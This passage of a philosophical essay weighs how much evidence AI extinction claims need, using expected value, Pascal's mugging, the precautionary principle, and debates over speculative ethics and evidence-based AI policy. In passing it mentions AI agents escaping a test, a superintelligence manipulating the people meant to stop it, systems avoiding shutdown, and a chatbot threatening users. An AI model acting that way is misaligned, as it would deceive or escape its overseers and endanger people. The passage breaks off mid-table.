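A short calculation gives the standard each should use. Let *M* be the cost of ignoring a danger that is real, and *F* the cost of responding to one that isn't. If the danger has probability *p*, ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, assuming that the response works. Responding is therefore better when:

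p > F / (F + M)

If sending a heart attack patient home is 99 times as bad as testing a healthy one, doctors should run the tests whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 percent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than 91 percent sure.

In court, the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that in the debate about AI, the burden falls on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring a real threat to humanity would be far worse than worrying about a false one. He thinks anyone who calls this unfair to one side has misunderstood the principle.

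Price is right about worrying, but *F*, the harm from a false alarm, depends on how people respond. If a journal publishes a few needless articles, the harm is small, so a low probability of danger is enough to justify them. The probability must be much higher to justify governments giving up genetic engineering, because a false alarm might then deprive millions of patients of treatment. Price mostly asks people not to dismiss the danger, and he is right about who bears the burden of proof for that modest request, but Joy asked for far more.

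Rudner's argument also seems to imply that scientists should adjust their conclusions to suit the stakes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that anyone can live entirely by probabilities, because human minds can't keep track of so many. He thinks people have to treat most of their uncertain beliefs as settled, and reopen them when the stakes change. Someone who has checked a revolver and found it empty may say he knows it isn't loaded. If a friend then aims it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no.

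Hansson would keep the standards of science strict but let governments act on weaker evidence. Evidence that a chemical is poisonous may be too weak to include in a textbook but strong enough for a factory to stop using it. Scientists still have to judge the studies, so that officials don't act on a misreading. Waiting for proof can also mean never acting, because some harms are too small to detect. If a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 percent, it causes five extra cases, and no study of those people could distinguish that increase from chance.

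Hansson acknowledges a difficulty with this compromise. A toxicologist who lowers her standard of evidence for one chemical still relies on results from biochemistry that met the old standard. In principle she should reconsider those too, but nobody has time to do that for the whole of science.

### Why stakes are not evidence

In the formula, a larger *M* lowers the probability needed for action but does not change *p*. Suppose a friend tells you not to eat a wild mushroom because it is ugly. You should leave it alone, since many edible mushrooms have deadly lookalikes. But your friend's argument is as bad as it would be if the worst outcome were a stomach ache.

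The same applies to Joy's argument. The horror of extinction can make a low probability worth acting on, but it can't establish that probability or make up for an unsupported premise about self-copying robots.

Price advises decision makers to listen to experts, especially when the news is unwelcome, and says any practical use of his principle will have to rely on their expertise. The *Challenger* disaster is a good example of why. Boisjoly and his colleagues worked on the boosters, understood how the seals could fail and had data on the effects of cold. But that means their argument was strong. A risk of one in 100 would have justified a delay under almost any standard, so the disaster illustrates the danger of ignoring good evidence better than the need to accept weak evidence.

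Price admits that AI experts are less directly connected to the danger they warn about, since nobody has yet built the machines that people fear most. Leading researchers also disagree about the danger. An expert's warning is evidence to the extent that she would be less likely to give it if the danger were not real. Boisjoly's warning easily meets that test, because an engineer has little to gain by delaying his own company's launch. The test is harder to apply to AI, since people who fear it are more likely to study its dangers.

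Price asks whether the sceptics have allowed for the chance that they are wrong, but this demand can also become impossible to meet. If the acceptable risk is one in 10 million, a sceptic would have to be wrong less than once in 10 million such judgments, and hardly anyone reasons that reliably about anything. Nobody could then dismiss any claim that something will end the world, even the claim that too much yodelling will wake a monster under the Alps.

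### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies religious belief. In a well-known version that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward if you hand it over, or threatens enormous harm if you refuse.

Suppose he wants $10 and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill 10¹⁵ people in another universe. You give this a probability of one in 10²⁰. If you value a life at $10 million, refusing has an expected cost of:

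10¹⁵ × 10⁻²⁰ × $10,000,000 = $100

So it seems you should pay. If you object that one in 10³⁰ is a fairer estimate, he can raise the number of victims to 10²⁵, and the expected cost is $100 again. He can always add more zeros. A government that followed this reasoning would have to obey whoever made the most extravagant claim.

If tiny probabilities count whenever the possible harm is large enough, Price's principle might prohibit almost everything. He recognises this objection and imagines NASA asking whether Thiokol wanted it *never* to launch.

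### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One reply is to treat any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, as zero. People routinely do something like this when they ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite.

Ignoring every outcome below some threshold of probability has odd results. A laboratory might run 1,000 experiments, each with a one in two million chance of disaster. Each risk falls below the threshold, but together they add up to about one in 2,000. Almost any outcome also becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. If you have an even chance of living ten more happy years, each exact way those years might go has a tiny probability, so someone who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore all ten years.

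*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) repairs the rule so that it ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. The cutoff is still a problem because, if it is set at one in a million, a 0.9 in a million chance that everyone dies would matter less than a 1.1 in a million chance that one person dies.

They also show that the difficulty isn't limited to any particular rule. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and you accept. He then offers 100 years at a probability only 0.1 percent lower, and keeps making offers on the same terms. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of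 less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

Anyone who thinks about this case has to accept one of three uncomfortable positions:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain good, however large, there is some greater good that would be worth swapping it for at any probability above zero, however small.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, is worth a tiny drop in its probability.
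- *Non-transitivity*: each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call views that ignore tiny probabilities "timid" and describe the problems with them. Many timid views put an upper limit on how good the world can be. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be close to that limit, and then helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly count as an improvement. It seems absurd that the value of helping them should depend on distant galaxies. Timid views can also still favor long shots, since a gamble with a probability just high enough not to be ignored can outweigh a certain good.

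Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person will give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite one. She must also accept that some gambles are better than all their possible outcomes, so whatever she won from such a gamble, she would trade it for another try.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, you can donate $2,000 for bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or for research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might let infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. Even if your gift has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, expected value theory favours the research. Wilkinson finds this as strange as anyone does, but he thinks rejecting fanaticism is worse, partly because our choices would then depend on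 remote matters such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

He also warns against trusting our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. This is a good reason to doubt our horror at the positronium gamble. But the case against timidity also depends on intuitions, including the feeling that each of the devil's swaps is worth taking, and those may be no more reliable.

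Other responses are less drastic. According to a *Summary* of his work, Christian Tarsney argues that a person's preferences may reasonably be incomplete, so that she is committed to neither fanaticism nor its opposite. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further and treats decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when it gives bad results. That advice is sensible for thought experiments about devils and muggers, but less helpful to an official facing a one in 100,000 risk of a serious pandemic, who needs to know whether the theory is giving a bad result in that case.

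### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell, responds in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) by distrusting the estimate instead of ignoring the probability. He compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second, because three reviews are weak evidence.

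A beer-rating website deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average, to every beer's real ones. If we rate the restaurants the same way, the first one's rating drops to about 3.97 and the second's only to about 4.70.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. Before looking at an estimate, we have some expectation based on experience, called a prior. The estimate has an error, whose size we measure by its variance, the square of its typical size. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, we should weight each by one divided by its variance:

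adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Suppose ordinary actions have an average value of 0 with a variance of 1, and somebody estimates that a certain action has a value of 10. The estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 20, so its error variance is 100. Then:

(0/1 + 10/100) / (1/1 + 1/100) = 0.1 / 1.01, or about 0.1

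The estimate has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size. If the estimate had been reliable, with an error variance of only 1, the adjusted value would have been 5.

The mugger does even worse. If the typical error is always as large as the claim itself, a claim of size *X* has an adjusted value of *X* / (*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Making the claim larger now weakens the mugger's case, which fits the common-sense view that a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a trillion.

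This works very well against the mugger, partly because it assumes that extremely valuable actions are almost impossible. With a normal prior, the chance that an action has a value of 10 or more is about one in 10²³ before anyone makes an estimate. Experience shows that such actions are more common than that. The people who eradicated smallpox, for example, did vastly more good than most people ever do.

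Suppose instead that one action in 10,000 does a million times as much good as an ordinary one. An analysis identifies a particular action as one of these, and it is ten times as likely to do so if the action really is one than if it isn't. The chance that the action is one of the rare ones rises to about one in 1,000, so its expected value is still about 1,000 times that of an ordinary action. Whether the adjustment is enough to dismiss a large claim therefore depends heavily on how rare we think large effects are. Karnofsky concedes that it is often unclear which prior to use, and says he trusts his informal objections more than the formula.

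Still, if two people each claim that a policy will prevent extinction and one of them is guessing, we should give the guess less weight. The same applies to reassuring claims. If a safety report puts a danger at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues would raise that estimate.

### Whether the claimed risks are tiny

Price says the mugging objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) made a similar point in reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had criticised AI safety charities for relying on minute chances of saving 10⁵⁴ future people. According to the essay, the movement rarely uses that argument and doesn't need it.

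A mugger could claim a probability of 50 percent, so the probability that matters is the one a reader reaches after weighing the claim. Price's argument holds up on this point. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the danger at about 0.1 percent, which is 10,000 times his aviation figure. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think people overstate small risks, but a reader can reach one in 1,000 without believing in magic or exotic matter. When everyone's life is at stake, any sensible threshold for ignoring a probability would be lower than that.

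Even when a danger is large, any one person may have only a tiny chance of affecting it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, a $100 million research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk, and a donor pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme with $1,000. Her chance of making the difference is then one in 200 million. That small chance doesn't make her donation a case of Pascal's mugging. A single voter also has a tiny chance of changing the result of an election, and a country can reasonably want its citizens to vote.

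But if she multiplies her chance by the eight billion people alive, her $1,000 appears to save 40 lives, which should make her suspicious. The result depends on the guess that the programme removes a hundredth of the risk, which nobody has measured. Karnofsky would shrink this sort of estimate. Price's answer removes the worry about tiny probabilities of disaster, but not about badly supported estimates of what a precaution would achieve.

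### Arguments from mere possibility

Often nobody can give a useful probability. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, looks at how people argue in that situation, using nanotechnology as his example. He calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action may have some consequence. People use such arguments to oppose an action because it could lead to something bad, or to recommend it because it could lead to something good. Opponents of nanotechnology warned that it could lead to mind control, and enthusiasts promised that it could clear people's arteries. Hansson noticed that each side saw the uncertainty in the other's prediction and played it down in its own.

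Mere possibility arguments aren't always bad. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, it makes sense to tell him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. He loses nothing by putting it down. But people can invent such arguments without limit. Almost anything you do might start a quarrel that ends in a war, but doing nothing might too, so this possibility shouldn't affect your decision.

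Hansson proposes two tests for ruling out weaker arguments. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people, but they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Since almost any useful new technology might do that, this fear isn't a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular.

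He later made these tests part of a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions, not only the one somebody has raised.
2. Ask scientists to evaluate them, which may refute some and make others more precise.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by whether they are new, whether they have no limits in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems that are in balance.
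5. Imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and choose a course that people could defend in all of them.

Hansson calls the last step *hypothetical retrospection*. People looking back have to judge the decision by what the decision makers knew at the time and by present values, not by how things turned out. For futures in which nobody survives to look back, he allows an imaginary judge with the same moral standards.

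### Joy's proposal in five steps

The first step is to list the disasters that giving up the research might cause. A pandemic could arrive after scientists had abandoned the methods they needed to make a vaccine. Governments might have to spy on every laboratory, and a government with that power might never give it up. If only law-abiding countries stopped, the most dangerous machines might come from the others. Humanity might also lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid.

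Scientific evaluation changes this list a good deal. Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none is on course to hit us in the next century, so the asteroid is a weak reason to keep developing robots. The worry about vaccines becomes much stronger, because in 2020 researchers used genetic engineering to produce Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. On Joy's side, the fear of gray goo depends on an assembler that nobody has built. The danger from capable machines is better supported, since Carlsmith and others have described a mechanism and AI agents have already broken out of a test.

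Joy's proposal about genetic engineering is the hardest to defend under the test of alternative effects. The same knowledge could help someone make a plague or help doctors stop one. These two effects aren't perfectly balanced, because natural diseases have never come close to ending humanity, while someone might design one to spread further. But natural epidemics certainly will kill people, and a broad ban would leave doctors less able to prevent those deaths. For robots, the opposite effect would be machines that save humanity from extinction. That is possible but has less support than Carlsmith's route to disaster, so Joy's worry about robots passes the test more easily.

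Whether Joy's argument passes the test of alternative causes depends on who gives up the research. If every country did and kept its promise, nobody would build the robots, and the argument would pass. If only some did, others might build the robots anyway, and the danger might be nearly as great as before. Max More raised this objection, and it is strongest for AI, because a computer program is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

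The criteria for seriousness give these results for four of the possibilities:

| Possible disaster | New? | Unlimited in space and time? | Interferes with a complex system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots displace people. | Yes | Yes, if they copy themselves | Yes, the economy and perhaps nature |
| Someone releases an engineered plague. | Partly | Worldwide, but it might burn out | Yes |
| A pandemic strikes after vaccine research has stopped. | No | Worldwide, but it might burn out | No more than past pandemics |
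| Governments enforce the ban with permanent surveillance. | Partly | Possibly | Yes, political life |

Joy's argument is strongest on this point. Past experience offers little comfort about robots because nothing like them has existed. But a disaster can meet all three criteria and still be very unlikely, as the yodelling monster would be. A worldwide ban on whole fields of science would also be new and would interfere with medicine and the economy, so it deserves some suspicion by the same criteria.

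The last step is to consider how people in 2060 would judge three policies. If governments had allowed the research without safeguards and machines had then taken control, that choice would be very hard to defend, because many experts had warned them and some safeguards would have been cheap. If governments had adopted Joy's broad ban and millions had then died for lack of a vaccine, they would have to explain why they gave up a proven benefit for an argument with so many unsupported premises. The third policy is to continue most research, fund safety work and forbid a few especially dangerous designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. If that ended in disaster, people might say the rules had been too weak, but they could at least see why governments had chosen them.

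So Hansson's procedure favours something closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's version. The result still depends on how probable the danger seemed, given what people knew at the time. Somebody who thought the danger from machines was 50 percent would find the third policy indefensible. The procedure is still useful because it makes Joy's supporters and opponents look for the harm in the policy they prefer, whether that is stopping or going on.

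### Precaution in both directions

People who share Joy's outlook often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which has many versions. A mild one, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This rules out one bad reason for delay but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

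The philosopher Neil Manson found in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each specifies a kind of damage, how much we have to know about the link between an activity and that damage, and what we should do about it. Under the most extreme version, we should stop any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe, however improbable the catastrophe is.

Manson objects that this version of the principle defeats itself, because the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. A worldwide ban on AI research might start a war between countries that suspected each other of cheating, and the war might go nuclear. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule something out, the principle rules out both the research and the ban. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since there might be a god who punishes people for believing in order to win a bet. So does the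 mugger's argument, because he might kill those people only if you pay.

A defender could answer that the two possibilities are not equally likely, which is often true. But then she is comparing probabilities, which the extreme version was supposed to make unnecessary.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle that avoids this. He borrowed it from John Rawls's discussion of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually far too cautious. Anyone who followed it every day would never cross a road. Gardiner argues that it makes sense when three conditions hold:

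- The decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that his principle applies only to realistic outcomes, which excludes far-fetched threats such as Pascal's mugger or imaginary monsters. This condition is much like Hopster's demand for positive support, and it means that a reader has to examine the evidence before using the principle.

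Joy's broad ban meets the first condition fairly well, since nobody has reliable probabilities for what robots will do. It fails the second because some people care a great deal about what they would lose, such as a patient whose illness only genetic engineering might cure, or Danny Hillis, who wanted to live to 200. The ban could also lead to unacceptable outcomes, such as a pandemic without vaccines, so it isn't clear that its worst case is the least bad.

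The case for the guideline against machines that copy themselves in a natural environment is much stronger. Engineers can make almost anything people want without such machines, so following the guideline would mean giving up little, and it is hard to think of a catastrophe the guideline would cause. Someone who considers Joy's argument poor could still support the guideline, as long as she thinks runaway machines are a realistic possibility.

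## Deciding how much attention the claim deserves

A guideline against self-copying machines would take little effort to follow, but most responses to a claim like Joy's use resources that other problems also need. A philosopher who spends a year on robot takeovers can't spend it on organ donation, and a parliament has time for only a few laws about AI. Some critics therefore object to speculative claims without trying to refute them. They say these claims draw attention away from existing problems.

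### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, worked this objection out in detail. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised people who debated the ethics of using nanotechnology to make humans immortal or far more intelligent. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People begin with a conditional: if some technology became possible, it would raise a serious ethical problem.
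2. They then treat the problem as one that needs an answer now, without showing that the technology is likely.
3. Ethical concern is scarce, so whatever people spend on one problem is lost to others.
4. Technologies that exist now, or soon will, need that concern more than improbable ones do.
5. So people should stop debating improbable technologies as if they were on their way, and turn to the present.

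Nordmann calls dropping the "if" *foreshortening*. He accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He objects to turning this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. This is his clearest example, but he doesn't name anyone who made the second claim.

According to the minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. Whoever drafted the minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. But the result depends on what "similar" means. If patients gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach about 173 by 2020, or some 20 letters. They would reach about 1.4 million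 bits a minute, far faster than speech, if their speed instead multiplied by 20 every four years.

Nordmann thought no existing trend led to the communication of thoughts at the speed of speech. By 2023, two teams had reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of conversation. He could answer that these implants detect attempts to move the mouth, not thoughts. But he had also listed the privacy of brain data among the questions people were asking too soon, and in 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to data recorded from the nervous system.

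Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. He says people first made sure that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, without holding ethical debates about life under water. They asked about the present conditions that decide whether the "if" will come true. He adds that we can recognise a reasonable extrapolation because it underlies research that somebody is already funding. Companies now pay for work on AI systems that improve AI systems, so by Nordmann's own test, ethicists should examine that goal, whatever they think of Joy's predictions about robots.

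Nordmann also accuses Nick Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so it was important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann compares this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison would be fair if Bostrom had concluded that human-level AI was likely, but he only asked people to consider the possibility, and that request looks sensible now.

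Another objection is that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as something other than we are. This may be a problem for people who want to become superhuman, but it is much less of a problem for Joy, because understanding death doesn't require imagining being a different creature.

### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in 2008 that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and said people should ask what is most valuable and try to promote it, which sometimes means preparing for an event that will probably never happen.

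This is a good reply to Nordmann's last step. If concern is scarce, we should direct it where it does the most good. That gives us a reason to rank problems, and an improbable catastrophe might rank above a nuisance that is certain to happen. Nordmann would have to show that speculative problems always rank low, and he doesn't. But to rank problems, Roache needs at least a rough idea of how probable each one is. One of her examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, and people disagreed precisely about how probable that was.

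In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Sven Ove Hansson, who named the mere possibility argument, distinguishes two uses of far-fetched examples. In moral theory, an example is relevant if the theory is meant to cover it. A story about uploaded minds can test a theory of personal identity that applies to every conceivable conscious being, but it can't refute one that applies only to creatures like us. Bringsjord's question about downloading yourself into a machine is a legitimate example of this kind.

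Hansson thinks unrealistic examples do harm in applied ethics whenever they distract from urgent problems. He complains that specialists in the ethics of neuroscience have worried about machines that read or control minds while neglecting patients whose personalities may change after surgeons implant electrodes in their brains.

He also shows how to dismiss a frightening possibility without absolute proof. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Chemists soon showed that it didn't exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism took more work to dismiss. Researchers compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has found a plausible mechanism. It remains possible in the barest sense that the vaccine causes autism, but it is equally possible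 that it prevents autism, or that merry-go-rounds cause autism.

Hansson's charge of harm depends on whether speculation displaces other work. King, Whitaker and Jones give examples from the life sciences in *Speculative Ethics* (2011). They think that gray goo, the runaway replicators that Joy feared, probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanoparticles, though they don't measure how much attention was lost. Eric Drexler, who first described gray goo, later wished he had never coined the term. King and colleagues also say that arguments about the moral status of embryos crowded out other questions about stem cells, such as whether researchers exploit the women who provide eggs. But scientists really were destroying embryos, so an issue can crowd out others without being speculative.

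The Human Genome Project, however, suggests that speculation can be worth the money even when its predicted dates are wrong. The project set aside 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. Genetic medicine arrived much more slowly than its leaders had predicted, but King and colleagues conclude that the early work on these questions helped governments write useful guidelines and laws.

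*The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023), a more recent defence of speculation, describes three uses for it. Imagining a new technology can expose a present injustice. For example, an artificial womb that could replace pregnancy doesn't exist, but asking who would be pressed to use one draws attention to how hospitals treat pregnant women now. Speculation can also prepare questions and concepts for later research, and it can be worth pursuing without any practical result. Johnson and Romanis add the conditions that scholars should say what their speculation is for, examine how their own position shapes it, and avoid technological determinism, the belief that a technology will come whatever people do.

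Nordmann does not object to using imaginary machines to think about the present, so he disagrees with Johnson and Romanis mainly about preparing for the future. Moravec's forecast violates the condition about determinism, because he expects robots to succeed us no matter how long taxes delay them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The same dispute has arisen over AI. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered said that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI does today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad, who doubts the singularity on other grounds, has argued that companies use such talk to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause.

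Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write the complaint out as an argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
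- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives, who also had great influence over policy, usually played the dangers down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it have held steady or grown.

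This is decent evidence that nobody has forgotten about present harms. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction caused no distraction, because overall interest in AI rose sharply after 2022, and concern about present harms might have risen even more without that talk. Newsom's veto is also inconclusive, since legislators had already spent months on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

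An experiment can deal with the problem of comparison because researchers decide who hears about extinction. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is the best evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to the public. But a survey of worries can't show how ministries divide their time or foundations divide their money, and time or money spent on one problem isn't available for another.

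Swoboda and colleagues also examine two other reasons for not spending much on extinction scenarios. One is that AI endangers us only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, which we should be correcting anyway. They reply that this is false if researchers working separately could create a danger without any of them being careless. They add that it is true if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, but then it doesn't identify which failings to correct, and finding that out may require studying the extinction scenarios.

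The other reason is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer in the first place. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it could manipulate those meant to stop it. The earlier chances are better, but people have to be watching for them, which is a reason to pay some attention to the danger.

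### The quarrel over evidence-based AI policy

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before they make rules. Newsom defended his veto by saying that rules for AI should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand how much danger AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take the milder position that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

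Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study some harms less because they are harder to measure, and many researchers take money from the companies that new rules would affect. A record without accidents can also mislead, as *Challenger*'s nine successful flights did before the 1986 disaster.

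Their solution depends on distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their contents is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

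Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks, and could protect employees who report violations. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 in February 2025, and Britain and Canada one each.

Recent calls for more evidence have been compared with the words of a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and a physicist who opposed action on the climate in 1990. The resemblance is striking but proves little. The doctor was wrong because the US Surgeon General had published strong evidence against smoking a year earlier. Someone could use the same words when there is little evidence and be right.

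Casper and colleagues are also rather quick to call the costs of registration "practically negligible". That may be true of filling in a form, but a thorough outside assessment takes skilled people a long time, and a small company will find it harder to pay for than a large one. They have a better answer to the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws later. If that happens, it will be because legislators found the reports convincing, and a democracy shouldn't withhold information to prevent that.

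The two sides are closer than they sound. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for registration and incident reports, though they don't say what regulators should do about them, and Casper and colleagues don't ask for bans on weak evidence. The real opponents of the 15 measures are people like Casado, who want hardly any new rules until the research is done.

### Matching attention to support

The same reasoning applies to all five levels of attention, and a response needs less support if people can easily undo it.

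| Level | Support it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the claim aside | None: it has no plausible mechanism, or tests have gone against it | The MMR vaccine as a cause of autism |
| Examine it | A definite claim that experts can check at modest cost | Polywater in 1969 |
| Fund research | A realistic possibility, and results that could change what people do | Whether AI systems can avoid being shut down |
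| Prepare | A realistic danger, if the precaution is cheap or useful anyway; good evidence if it is expensive | Incident reports for AI |
| Restrict | Good evidence of danger, unless the restriction is narrow or brief | The pause in some genetic experiments in 1974 |

Price would require less support for a claim if the possible harm were greater. The grades Uuk and colleagues gave to studies of AI can help readers judge how much support a claim has.

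The last example in the table shows that people can adopt a restriction before there is proof. In July 1974, soon after first modifying DNA, biologists voluntarily put off certain experiments. They met in February 1975, agreed on safeguards and resumed the work.

Other restrictions have been much harder to lift. In the early 1980s many countries barred men who had sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of the supply. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson found that many countries still had one in 2020, which reduced the number of donors and encouraged prejudice. A government that restricts something on weak evidence should therefore set a date when the restriction will end unless somebody renews it.

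### What a study is worth

Research is valuable to a decision maker when its results could change the decision. If a study can't change whether a government bans a technology, it can't prevent any harm. Economists call the expected gain from better decisions the *value of information*.

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the danger is real with probability *p*. A study would cost $10 million. If the danger is real, the study has a 10 percent chance of finding it in time, and the response then has a 10 percent chance of working. The expected benefit of the study is:

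*p* × 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = *p* × $100 billion

The study is worth its cost if *p* × $100 billion is more than $10 million, or if *p* is above 1 in 10,000. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $100 million, ten times the cost.

The calculation assumes that the study never raises a false alarm. If it has a 1 percent chance of raising one when there is no danger, and responding costs $10 billion, false alarms add almost $100 million to the expected cost. The study is then worthwhile only if the danger is more likely than about 1 in 900. A careless study can therefore do more harm than good when the danger is unlikely, even if the study itself is cheap.

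### When many claims compete

A study can be worth ten times its cost and still not deserve the money. Suppose a government has $30 million for research and receives four proposals, each for $10 million. The figures are invented, except that the last row uses the calculation without false alarms:

| Subject of the study | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hospital software | $400 million | $40 |
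| New infectious diseases | $300 million | $30 |
| Failures of the power grid | $200 million | $20 |
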